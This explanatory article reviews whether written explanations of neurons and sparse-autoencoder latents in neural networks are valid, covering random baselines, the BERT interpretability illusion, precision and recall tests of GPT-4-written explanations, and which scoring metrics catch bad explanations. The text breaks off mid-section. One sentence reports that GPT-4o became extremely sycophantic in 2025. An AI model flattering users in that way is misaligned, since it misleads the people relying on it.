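# Do interpretability explanations of neural networks replicate? Random baselines, repeat tests and the tea-leaf critique

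## How neurons and features are explained, and what the tea-leaf critique says

Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots and image recognisers. Many of its results are short written explanations. A researcher takes one small part of a network, looks at the inputs that activate it most, and writes down what those inputs have in common, such as dog snouts, French text or figures of speech. Language models now do much of this writing because a single network can yield millions of parts to explain.

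Critics complain that much of this work resembles reading tea leaves. The leaves always form some pattern, and a practised reader can always get a story out of it. The story may be good even if nothing in the leaves supports it. Neuron explanations would have the same fault if the method produced fluent, believable ones whether or not the network contained what they describe.

### Neurons, and why they are hard to label

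A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer consists of neurons, and each neuron does one small calculation:

    a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the neuron's weights, b is a constant, and f is a fixed function. A common choice for f is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The result, a, is the neuron's activation on that input. Text enters a language model in tokens (words or pieces of words), and every neuron has a new activation at every token. The weights come from training, an automatic process that adjusts them to improve the network's outputs. No one chooses a role for each neuron, so if a neuron has one, researchers have to discover it after training.

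A feature is a property of the input that a network is thought to represent, such as the colour red or a dog snout. Nelson Elhage and colleagues wrote in *Toy Models of Superposition* that "it would be very convenient" if single neurons matched single features, in a passage quoted in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. But a neuron often responds to several features, and researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The standard example, retold in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* (2023), is a neuron in an image model that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

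Elhage and colleagues proposed superposition as the reason. A layer of 1,000 neurons can hold at most 1,000 features if each feature has its own neuron, and a network that handles all of written English could use far more. The layer can hold more if each feature corresponds to a *direction*, meaning a particular mixture of activations across many neurons, and the directions can overlap.

An example with two neurons shows how this would work. Suppose that French text gives the pair of activations (1, 0), computer code gives (−0.5, 0.87) and sports reporting gives (−0.5, −0.87). Drawn as arrows from a common point, the three pairs lie 120 degrees apart, so anyone who has both numbers can tell which feature is present. The first neuron is confusing on its own, because it goes up for French and down by the same amount for both code and sports. The drawback is that features interfere with each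 other when they occur together. A text that contains both French and code gives (0.5, 0.87), which makes each feature look half as strong as it is. This interference does little harm as long as most features are absent from most inputs, as the hypothesis assumes.

Superposition remains a hypothesis, and a prominent supporter abandoned it in October 2026. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, had co-written some of the work that made polysemantic neurons famous. In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he re-examined the cat-and-car neuron and argued that it detects one thing, a pointed V-shaped contour. According to *AI models may not be so opaque after all* in the Hindustan Times (2026), the neuron is also active on fox faces and pool tables, but not on a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

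In 2023, while at OpenAI, Cammarata interpreted 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an early language model. With newer AI tools, he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same network. The network is unchanged, but the tools are different, and perhaps the standard for "one meaning" is too. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reported that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, considers the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron too loose. Cammarata also reports roughly 90% for a much newer model, Qwen3-32B, but calls that audit preliminary. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything* (2026), warned against treating the rise from 1.7% to 90% as a like-for-like gain.

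The activations of one much-studied image neuron have now been used to support two neat explanations, "arbitrary mixture" and "pointed things". The second, Cammarata's, is better so far because it also covers pool tables and snails, which weren't needed to describe the cats and cars. But a clever reader could stretch it to fit other images.

### The sparse autoencoder

If features are directions, then neurons are the wrong things to label, and researchers first have to find the directions. Since 2023 they have usually used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network trained on the activations of the first. The SAE rebuilds a layer's activations from a large set of units, called latents, only a few of which can be active at once. Each latent is a candidate feature.

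Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, sets out the equations in *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), which is, unusually for this literature, the annotated lyrics of a song about feuding interpretability methods:

    h  = f(W_E(x − b_D) + b_E)      (encoder)
    x′ = W_D h + b_D                (decoder)

Here x is the layer's list of d activations and h is the much longer list of m latent activations. The encoder's weights W_E decide which latents are active. Each column of the decoder's weights W_D holds the direction that one latent adds back, and x′ is the rebuilt version of x. The two b's are constants. In the simplest variant, training lowers this sum:

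    loss = ‖x − x′‖² + λ(|h₁| + |h₂| + … + |h_m|)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. Newer variants enforce sparsity differently. TopK, for instance, keeps the k largest latent activations and sets the rest to zero.

For example, an SAE for the two-neuron layer could have three latents whose decoder directions are the three arrows for French, code and sport. Its encoder weights are the same arrows, b_D is zero, each encoder constant is −0.05, and λ is 0.1. A strongly French text gives x = (2, 0).

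1. The encoder's weighted sums are 2, −1 and −1. With the constants added they become 1.95, −1.05 and −1.05.
2. ReLU removes the negative numbers, so h = (1.95, 0, 0). Only the French latent is active.
3. The decoder returns 1.95 times the French arrow: x′ = (1.95, 0).
4. The squared error is 0.05² = 0.0025 and the penalty is 0.1 × 1.95 = 0.195, which makes a loss of 0.1975.

A perfect copy, with the French latent at 2, would have had a loss of 0.2, so training leads to the slightly wrong answer. Potts describes this as a standing tension in the method, because pushing harder for sparsity makes the latents look more interpretable but represent the layer less faithfully.

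The second weakness matters more for replication. If the SAE has a fourth latent that points in the same direction as the French one, it can put 1.95 on one of them, or 1 on the first and 0.95 on the other. The reconstruction and the penalty are the same either way, so both solutions have the same loss. In a real network the two French latents would come to respond to different kinds of French text, and a researcher would find two features where another training run might have produced one.

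### From activations to a sentence

An SAE outputs numbers, and a separate procedure is used to explain them in words. Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI pioneered the automated version of this procedure in 2023, and it works in much the same way for neurons and latents.

The researcher first runs a large body of text through the network, records the unit's activation at every token, and keeps the excerpts with the highest values (some pipelines also sample from the middle of the range). A language model, the explainer, then receives these excerpts with the active words marked. In an example from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, the marked words are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and the obvious explanation is "common English idioms". In one version of the instructions, the explainer lists a few interesting tokens, searches them for patterns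 "if there are any", and notes what the excerpts share. It then lists the words that the unit makes more likely as the next token, and finally writes an explanation.

The auto-interpretability score then measures how well a second language model can predict where the unit is active from the written explanation alone. There are three main ways to compute it.

In simulation, the method of Bills and colleagues, the scoring model predicts the unit's activation at every token of a text, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. If five tokens have true activations of 0, 0, 6, 0, 2 and the predictions are 0, 0, 8, 0, 0, the correlation is 0.94, although the explanation missed one of the two places where the unit was active. The score is high because the strong activation dominates the sum. Simulation can therefore give high scores to explanations that fit only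 the most intense cases, which are the ones the explainer was shown.

Detection is a less demanding test. The scoring model gets a shuffled set of whole excerpts, only some of which activate the unit, and picks out the ones that fit the explanation. If five of ten excerpts activate the unit, and the model finds four of them and wrongly accepts one other, it has sorted eight out of ten correctly, where guessing would give five. In fuzzing, the scoring model sees excerpts with some words marked and judges whether the unit was active on those words. An explanation that names the right kind of document but the wrong word in it can do well on detection and badly on fuzzing. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, released an open-source pipeline that writes explanations and scores them in these ways, because an SAE can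 have millions of latents, too many for people to read.

Scores of this kind are a real advance on judging explanations by reading excerpts, but they measure something narrow. Potts points out that even a perfect score shows only that the explanation is enough to identify the input pattern. It does not show what the unit contributes to the network's output. The score also depends on which texts the activating excerpts are compared with. If the non-activating texts in a detection test were all tables of figures, "English prose" would get a perfect score as an explanation of the idiom latent.

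### Five separate charges

"Tea-leaf reading" is a loose term for at least five complaints. Each calls for different evidence, and a method can have one of these faults without the others.

One criticism is that the reader supplies the meaning. A person or language model shown twenty excerpts and asked for their common theme will find one. EleutherAI's instructions allow that there may be no pattern, but still ask for an explanation. Three idioms among a latent's excerpts are strong evidence that it responds to idioms only if random sets of excerpts seldom show an equally striking pattern.

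Another criticism is that even with an ideal reader, a network that has learned nothing may give the same result. Language has regularities of its own, so a unit with random weights will still tend to be active on similar words in similar places. A tidy explanation of such a unit describes the text rather than anything the network learned. To find out how much of a result comes from the text, researchers use a random baseline, which means applying the same method to something with the learned content removed. (In a similar case from brain research, a scanner registered activity in a dead salmon.) *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) makes this criticism for language models and SAEs. A transformer is the standard design of a language model.

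A second training run may also give a different answer. The French latents above show how this can happen without anyone making a mistake. If the loss does not determine which latents exist, that depends on the random numbers from which training starts. An explanation may therefore be accurate about a latent that another run would never have produced.

A finding can also be reliable for the model and inputs studied but fail for others. Much of the best-known work used small models because they are easier to study, but the models people worry about are large, and the findings may not apply to them. Likewise, an explanation drawn from encyclopedia articles may not hold for computer code, or for the same task in another format.

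The last charge is that even a correct explanation may not help anyone do something they could not do more simply. In 2024 the AI company Anthropic turned up the latents connected with the Golden Gate Bridge in its model Claude, which then brought up the bridge in all its answers. Changing a latent's activation in order to change the output is called steering. Potts notes that Anthropic did not compare this with simply asking the model, in the prompt, to talk about the bridge. He has a stake in the comparison because he helped make AxBench, a benchmark on which prompting beat every method that works on a model's internals at the basic version of that task.

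Only some of these complaints concern repetition, and "it doesn't replicate" can mean several things. *Reproduction* means getting the same result from the same data and code. *Replication* means getting the result again in a fresh run or by another team. *Generalisation* means that the result holds for another model or another kind of input. Reproduction is the weakest evidence of the three, because an SAE trained with the same random seed will return the same latents, and a sufficiently deterministic explainer will label them in the same words, whether or not the labels are correct.

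Replication can be expensive. Potts estimates that retraining GemmaScope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) from Google DeepMind, would cost between $210,000 and $350,000 in training compute alone, before the cost of running the underlying model and storing its activations. This is probably an important reason why there are so few independent repeats. Repetition also can't answer the complaint about random networks, because a method that produces explanations where there is nothing to explain may well produce the same ones every time.

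### Tea leaves in 2009

*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) had already applied the tea-leaf image to topic models, which are statistical programs that sort the vocabulary of a collection of documents into "topics", each a list of words with probabilities. Researchers would print the most probable words of a few topics, observe that they were about painting or about houses, and conclude that the program had found meaningful themes. Chang and colleagues noted that most papers either showed examples like these or simply asserted that the topics made sense.

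They replaced the assertion with a word-intrusion test. They took the five most probable words of a topic and added an intruder, a word that was improbable in that topic but probable in another, so that it would not stand out merely by being rare. They then shuffled the six words and asked people which one did not belong. Nearly everyone picks the apple in *dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow*, but in *car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire* people can only guess, and they find the intruder about one time in six. The score, called model precision, is the share of people who find the intruder.

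Eight paid workers on a web marketplace did each task. The topics came from three kinds of topic model, each with 50, 100 or 150 topics, trained on 8,447 *New York Times* articles and on 10,000 Wikipedia articles. A topic with *artist, exhibition, gallery, museum* and *painting* scored very well. In another, with *committee, legislation, proposal, republican* and *taxis*, seven of the eight workers rejected "taxis", although the topic model had placed it among the top five words. A reader skimming the output would have called this the politics topic and overlooked "taxis".

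The models that were best at predicting unseen documents also tended to have less interpretable topics. The correlated topic model usually led on prediction and did worst with the human judges. Chang and colleagues offer a possible explanation: because this model's topics are related to one another, the intruder may have come from a neighbouring topic and seemed to belong. Even so, prediction, the usual measure of quality, had clearly failed to track the interpretability that topic models were advertised as having.

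This precedent helps both sides. The word intrusion test has a known score for guessing, so a topic could fail it, and some did. Many others passed, and Chang and colleagues concluded that people do appreciate the coherence of topics and can use them to explore a document collection. The test establishes that human readers find a group of words coherent, which bears on the charge about the reader's imagination, but it cannot show whether the same groups would have appeared without any learning. This limit also applies to neural networks.

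### The critics, and a reply

Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, made the general case against evaluation by intuition in a 2023 series of essays written from an engineer's point of view. He argues that it treats hypotheses as conclusions. If a picture generated to excite a neuron looks like a dog, the idea that the neuron detects dogs is still a hypothesis. Casper considers it too weak a test to show that the neuron is active on photographs of dogs, because a neuron can correlate with dogs while doing something more complicated. He starts to be satisfied when somebody gets a useful result by removing the neuron. He adds that intuition rewards methods for explaining simple mechanisms and encourages researchers to show their best examples. As a spot check, he looked at all four papers accepted at NeurIPS 2021, a leading conference, with "interpretability" in their titles. He thought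 none of them tested its method in a way that would persuade an engineer.

Four papers are a small sample, and Casper's standard mixes truth with usefulness, even though a true explanation can be useless and a mislabelled direction can still help steer a model. But his complaint about untested hypotheses doesn't depend on the demand for usefulness, and it is hard to answer without testing them.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, a French AI-safety researcher, published a broader attack in the same year. He was less concerned with whether explanations are true than with whether they could ever make AI safer, and he rejected most of the roughly twenty proposed ways he considered. He cited an attempt to explain a behaviour of a model with just two layers. After four rounds of refinement, the explanation recovered 86% of the model's performance, but the researchers who produced it still did not expect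 to reach a fully understandable account. Segerie later became less pessimistic about the field's prospects, and gave the SAE as the main reason.

The reputation of SAEs then fell. In March 2025 Google DeepMind researchers announced that they would give SAEs lower priority. Two months later Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott published the bluntest version of the critique, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), in AI Frontiers. It combines an argument from principle with one from the field's track record.

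The argument from principle is about compression. A modern model's weights fill terabytes. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could summarise its behaviour in a paragraph, and add that if someone could, the model need not have been so large. A summary would also leave out the rare cases, where the danger often lies. They recommend working from the top down, as meteorologists do when they study weather without following molecules. This argument is persuasive against the hope that one person could understand a whole model. It is weaker against a label on a single latent, which isn't meant to explain the whole model. A million ten-word labels come to some sixty megabytes of text, and each can be right or wrong by itself.

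The track record is the stronger half of Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument. They list methods that caused excitement and then disappointment, and their cases match the five charges rather well. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image said to have driven a decision, barely changed in a 2020 test when researchers set layers of the network to random values. A neuron in the language model BERT showed a compelling pattern on one set of sentences and a different pattern on another. A months-long study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, found components that seemed to carry out a task, but they performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. SAEs did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. The essay's conclusion that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" goes further than these cases support. Hendrycks also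 has an interest in the alternative that the essay recommends, a top-down method called representation engineering, because he helped to develop it. That method also relies on interpreting patterns of activation, so it needs random baselines as much as SAEs do.

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, responds to most of these points. Against the argument from complexity, he argues that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems built by people, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up trying to understand. Hendrycks and Hiscott use biology for the opposite purpose, noting that nobody explains an organism by starting from subatomic particles. The two comparisons are compatible. Potts disagrees with Hendrycks and Hiscott about the level at which understanding should start, and neither analogy can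 show whether neurons and latents are the right level.

Potts disagrees more directly about results, saying that one could make a very long list of improvements that came from studying the insides of networks. In 2013 a new method for attributing decisions to parts of an image led to a record-setting image classifier. The discovery of induction heads, components that continue a pattern seen earlier in a text, led to better designs for a rival type of language model. If these examples hold, it is wrong to call the field's results "roughly nonexistent". They offer less support for labelling neurons and latents, since none of them involves a written label that later passed a test. On safety Potts concedes the point, writing that he still had no success story to offer. When GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour and fixed it by changing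 its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, analysis of its internals played no part.

On SAEs specifically, Potts is closer to the critics than to the defenders. He said publicly in August 2024 that the field was converging on them without a record of successes to justify it. But he thinks the later reaction was just as hasty, as if people had concluded that carpentry was useless because a jigsaw cuts only certain shapes. The blogger agarriga also calls the dismissal an overcorrection in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*.

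Potts attributes a further defence to Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn of Anthropic, who argue that researchers in a young field who don't yet know its goals should be free to explore without fixed benchmarks. Potts has some sympathy with this, but he says that in linguistics, his own field, one famous research "program" has stayed a program for thirty years. In his experience, without agreed tests, attention goes to whoever already has it. He adds that his group built AxBench in a few months on very little money, so cost would be a weak excuse for a rich laboratory. Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos had called for falsifiable interpretability research several years earlier.

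Potts also applies the criticism about random networks to the methods he prefers, which swap activations between inputs to find the directions that cause a behaviour. The longer the list of activations, he writes, the more certain it becomes that a powerful enough search will find a direction correlated with almost any target. His group has therefore run random baselines since its first work of this kind. He puts the most trust in testing whether the discovered structure works on new cases, because the structure his methods find in random networks does not carry over to them in any meaningful way. He admits that researchers cannot run this test if they have already used every relevant example to find the feature.

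## Tests of whether an explanation predicts what the neuron does

If a neuron responds to idioms, it should be active on idioms that the explainer never saw and inactive on most other text. Anyone with access to the network can check this. Researchers have run such checks since 2021, and the results depend heavily on which texts they choose.

### The BERT illusion

The BERT neuron on Hendrycks and Hiscott's list of disappointments comes from *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), by Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues. BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. The researchers followed the usual procedure of running a dataset of sentences through the model, taking the sentences that activated a neuron most, and looking for a common theme. They then repeated the procedure with other datasets. Neuron 221 seemed to encode one simple concept on each of three datasets, but a different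 one each time.

The sentences that activate a neuron most strongly depend on the dataset as much as on the neuron, so an explanation based only on them can be wrong. Suppose a neuron's activation is about 5 on song titles, 4 on accounts of battles and 3 on clauses from contracts. Its top ten sentences would all be song titles on a music forum, accounts of battles in a history encyclopedia with few songs, and contract clauses in a legal archive. Three researchers with one dataset each would write three different explanations. Each explanation would fit its ten sentences but leave out the other two kinds of text that activate the neuron.

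Bolukbasi and colleagues also ran two controls. People who examined the top sentences found a pattern for 80% of neurons and for 82% of directions chosen at random among BERT's activations. When the sentences were chosen at random instead, people found a pattern only 14% of the time.

The 14% is evidence against the charge that readers see themes in anything, so the top sentences do resemble one another. But the 82% shows that the resemblance has little to do with the neuron, since a random direction works just as well. Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the effect partly to the geometry of BERT's activations. Sentences with similar meanings lie close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be neighbours that share a theme. They trace the rest to common text collections, each of which covers only a narrow part of possible English and so has its own furthest sentences.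 Because the illusion also affects directions, moving from neurons to the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't remove it.

An explanation can still be useful within its own dataset. "Contract clauses" may predict the invented neuron's activity very well on contracts, but taking it as the neuron's meaning would be a mistake. To avoid this, Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an explanation on several datasets.

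### GPT-4 explains GPT-2

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 instead of a human reader to explain all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. They scored each explanation by using it to simulate the neuron's activations, then correlating the simulated activations with the true ones.

The "vast majority" of the explanations scored poorly, according to OpenAI's public summary, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), a later study that reused the data, gives the average score as 0.15. A correlation of 0.15 accounts for only about 2% of the variation in a neuron's activation. Explanations for over 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI described most of those neurons as not very interesting. People wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did, though theirs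 also scored low. Scores were lower in deeper layers and fell steeply when the network being explained was larger.

GPT-2 XL dates from 2019, and the GPT-4 of early 2023 is a weak explainer by present standards, so the low average score is little evidence of how well a current model could explain neurons. The team's controls and choice of test texts remain more relevant than its scores.

One control was a lookup table that stores the neuron's average activation for each token and ignores the context. An explanation that predicts no better than this table adds no information about context. GPT-4 might also write explanations whose wording helps it predict activations but means nothing to people. To check for this, the team tested whether people preferred the explanations with higher scores, and people did.

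The team also had a stricter score, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, their notes for a university class, call the gold standard. It replaces the neuron's true activations with the simulated ones and measures how far the network's output shifts. It then compares this with the shift when the neuron is held at its average:

    ablation score = 1 − (shift with simulated activations) / (shift with average activation)

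The score is 1 if the output stays the same, and 0 if the simulation does no better than the average. Calculating it takes a lot of computation, so the team mostly used the correlation, which they found roughly agreed with it.

In one search, the team started from random directions in one layer, wrote an explanation for each, adjusted the direction so that its activations fitted the explanation better, and repeated the cycle. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, against 0.147 for the neurons of that layer. This is what we would expect if superposition is right, because under that hypothesis the meaningful units are directions. But we can't tell from the scores alone, because we would also expect them to be high if a search could find a direction to fit almost any explanation, which is the worry Potts has about his own methods.

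The team often tested explanations on a mixed sample of text excerpts, half with the highest activations and half random. This was sensible because most neurons are active so rarely that a small random sample may contain no activation, which leaves nothing to correlate. The mixed sample also gives some idea of how explanations would do if each neuron had only one meaning. But one member of the team, Leo Gao, noticed that the explanations were too broad, and a mixed sample is bad at detecting that fault.

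### Counting the errors

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger, Potts and colleagues (2023) looked for failures in the best of these explanations. They drew 300 at random from the roughly 1,700 that had scored at least 0.8, which covered the top 0.6% of the network's neurons, and built two sets of test sentences for each.

1. To find false positives, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted the explanation and write a sentence around each. The neuron should be active on all of them.
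2. To find false negatives, they searched a large body of text for words on which the neuron was active, and asked GPT-3.5 whether those words fitted the explanation. All of them should fit.

They checked the material by hand, found more than 95% of the sentences valid, and dropped the faulty and ambiguous ones.

The neuron was active on only 64% of the texts that fitted its explanation (the explanation's precision), and the explanation covered only 50% of the texts on which the neuron was active (its recall). The F1 score, a kind of average that is high only when precision and recall are both high, was 0.56.

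Huang and colleagues also paired each explanation with a random neuron from the network, and the F1 score dropped to 0.00. The explanations therefore contain real information about the particular neuron and are not tea leaves in the strict sense. A method that gave every neuron the same plausible explanation would have failed this control. But the explanations are wrong much more often than a score above 0.8 suggests. Within the sample, the GPT-4 score did not help predict the F1 score (the correlation was −0.1). This is partly because all 300 explanations came from the top of the range, where scores vary little, but it still means that users gained nothing by choosing an explanation scored 0.95 over one scored 0.85.

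One neuron was explained as "days of the week", but its errors suggest a different pattern. It responded to "Wednesday" in a sentence about a music class every Wednesday evening, but not to "Thursday" at the start of a sentence. It also responded to "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed the word "on", and many of the days it missed did not follow "on". The neuron seems to track something about what comes after "on", and days of the week are a common case.

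Another explanation was "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". Huang and colleagues wrote pairs of sentences that differed in one word, such as "negligible" or "drastic" in a sentence about the pandemic's impact on the economy. The neuron's activations were distributed similarly on the "big" and "small" words. A better explanation would have mentioned size in general, but the top excerpts happened to be about small things. They inspected 100 explanations with false negatives, and in at least six the neuron was also active on the opposite of what the explanation described. More often it was active on something unrelated that formed its own theme, as expected of a polysemantic neuron.

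It is fair to object that Huang and colleagues measured the 50% recall by counting any activation above zero, when GPT-4 had seen only the strongest ones and OpenAI had offered the explanations as accounts of those. Some of the activations that the explanations missed must be weak ones that nobody had tried to explain. The objection doesn't apply to the "small changes" neuron, whose activations on opposites were high, or to precision.

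Some errors also depend on how one reads the English. More than 30% of OpenAI's explanations contain the words "related to". If the explanation is "mentions of pizza and related food items", it is unclear whether lasagne should count. If it is "years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s", 1994 could be a hit or a miss. Explanations about spelling and other matters of form were more precise, at 0.78 against 0.62 for the rest, perhaps because they leave less to interpretation. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might work better than English, but the method would lose much of its appeal because fewer people could read the explanations.

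### Whether the neurons matter to the output

Potts warned that a good score does not show what a unit contributes to the output. That warning applies to these explanations too, as OpenAI had admitted. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. Such a neuron might make a capital letter more likely next, or it might help to count sentences.

Huang and colleagues tested for causal effect by swapping activations. In their example, the prompt is "The year after 2023 is", which a model should continue with 2024. The tester runs the same prompt with 2000 in place of 2023, records the activations of the neurons said to represent years, and puts those values into the run on 2023. If the neurons do represent the year, the model should now answer 2001.

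Huang and colleagues built two tasks for each of six common concepts, including numbers, verbs, places and people's names, and first checked that the network solved every task without help. For each concept they ranked neurons by how strongly GPT-4's explanations tied them to the concept, by how well their activations tracked it, and at random. They then swapped the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on of neurons in each ranking, using 256 pairs of prompts per task.

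Neurons chosen by explanation did about as well as neurons chosen at random, except on numbers, and even there they did far worse than neurons ranked by activation. Someone trying to edit what the model knows about capital cities, for example, would do about as well picking neurons at random as using the explanations to choose them.

Part of this failure comes from the neurons rather than the explanations. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron altered the network's behaviour in the expected way, and concluded that neurons are probably the wrong unit. But the ranking by activation worked well with the same neurons. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons on that ranking accounted for 80% of the causal effect. The ranking had the advantage of using activations on the test prompts themselves. Even so, GPT-4 lost information that was available in the activations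 when it turned them into a sentence.

### Rare latents and easy tests

How can an explanation score above 0.8 and be wrong a third of the time? Huang and colleagues give a small derivation. Take a neuron that is active only on "2000", with the explanation "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of what the explanation covers is wrong. OpenAI's score used ten excerpts, five with top activations and five random, and only an excerpt containing "2001" could expose the mistake. If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is

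    1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.005

In 199 tests out of 200, then, the faulty explanation can get a perfect score.

EleutherAI makes the same point about SAEs, using the example of a latent that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" is too broad, but random texts rarely reveal this because few of them contain "stop". This kind of test is weaker for latents that are active less often.

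The size of the problem is easy to underestimate. Suppose a latent is active on one text in 1,000. In a detection test with equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts, its explanation sorts 90% of both kinds correctly, which most people would call a good result. Now apply the explanation to 100,000 ordinary texts:

| | Texts | Flagged by the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Latent active | 100 | 90 |
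| Latent inactive | 99,900 | 9,990 |
| Total | 100,000 | 10,080 |

Of the 10,080 ordinary texts that the explanation flags, only 90 (about 0.9%) activate the latent, even though the explanation was right nine times out of ten in the test.

Such an explanation still has some value. A text it flags is nine times as likely to activate the latent as a text picked at random, which may be enough for a researcher who only wants a rough idea of what the latent is about. But it is not accurate enough to use in place of the activations, for instance to predict which requests will activate a latent labelled "deception".

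A larger test of the same kind helps less than one would hope. For half of the texts it flags to be correct, an explanation could wrongly flag only about 0.09% of inactive texts. Fifty random inactive texts are too few to confirm a rate that low. An explanation that wrongly flags 1% of inactive texts would make no errors on the fifty about 60% of the time, but on ordinary text only 8% of what it flags would activate the latent. Choosing difficult inactive texts, such as sentences with "stop" but without "don't", requires fewer texts than enlarging the random sample.

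### Testing the scores themselves

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) asked which of the field's scores can detect a bad explanation. They showed that 19 seemingly different evaluation methods all compare two lists. One list holds the neuron's activation on each input. The other holds a concept label for each input, which is 1 if the explanation fits and 0 if it doesn't. The methods differ mainly in where the labels come from and in the formula, or metric, that compares the lists.

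Their introductory example has six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active on the first three, so the correct explanation is "pet". Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pictures where the neuron is active and the explanation fits, divided by the number where at least one of these is true.

| Explanation | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
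| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall can't tell "pet" from "animal", and precision can't tell "pet" from "dog" or "cat". Only IoU singles out the right answer.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests. Both start from a correct explanation and damage its labels. In the missing labels test, each input that has the concept loses its label with a probability of one half, as if the explanation had become too narrow. In the extra labels test, random inputs gain the label until there are about twice as many as before, as if it had become too broad. These changes are large, so a usable metric's score should fall. They counted a fall of more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a low threshold. To pass, a metric had to fall by that much for more than 90% of neurons in both tests, on real units from vision and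 language models and on simulated ones that matched a concept perfectly.

Five of the 18 metrics passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and AUPRC (the area under the curve of precision against recall). These are some of the results on real units:

| Metric | Score fell after labels were removed | Score fell after labels were added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, ordinary sample | 99.4% | 99.9% | pass |
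| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | pass |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | pass |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | fail |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | fail |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | fail |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 87.8% | 60.3% | fail |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | fail |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | fail |

The two correlation rows use the same formula, which is one of the best metrics in the study when inputs are drawn evenly but fails on the mixed sample of top and random inputs. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this explains Huang and colleagues' finding, since oversampling the top inputs makes the correlation behave more like recall, and recall gives high scores to broad explanations. They also list Anthropic's best-known SAE studies, from 2023 and 2024, among those that used a rank-based correlation on a mixed sample, a combination that failed as well.

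Most of the failures occur because the neuron is rarely active. When a neuron is active on more than 10% of inputs, every metric except recall can detect the extra labels. At lower rates, balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on active and inactive inputs, can miss them. For example, if an explanation perfectly matches a latent that is active on one text in 1,000, doubling the labels adds about one wrong label per 1,000 inactive texts. The success rate on inactive texts falls from 1 to 0.999, so balanced accuracy falls only from 1 to 0.9995, even though the explanation is now wrong about half of the texts it covers. F1 falls from 1 to 0.67. A detection test with equal numbers of active and inactive texts measures balanced accuracy, so the 90% in the earlier example has the same weakness.

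Oikarinen and colleagues got essentially the same results when they replaced the random extra labels with those of an actual broader concept. They checked this because real explanations don't go wrong by having labels added at random, so the original tests might not reflect practice. They also tried the metrics on neurons whose function is known, chiefly those in the final layer of a classifier, where each neuron stands for one answer. They measured how consistently each metric ranks correct explanations above incorrect ones. Ordinary correlation scored highest, at 0.88 out of 1. The mixed-sample version scored 0.66, slightly below plain recall.

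They call the two tests necessary but not sufficient, because a metric that passes both can still mislead. Cosine similarity, for example, is very sensitive to a neuron's average activation.

### Human judges on image networks

Human judgement is an alternative to automatic scores, and researchers have used it a good deal for image networks. Perhaps the most common check is to show paid workers the pictures that activate a neuron most and ask whether the explanation fits them. This again measures only recall, because the workers never see the other pictures. If a neuron responded only to pets, they could accept "animal" as readily as "pet".

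Roland Zimmermann and colleagues set people a harder task in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). A feature visualisation is a picture that a program generates to activate one unit of a network as strongly as possible. Researchers had widely used these pictures as evidence of what a unit detects. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a patch covered in a different place, and had to say which copy activated the unit more, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

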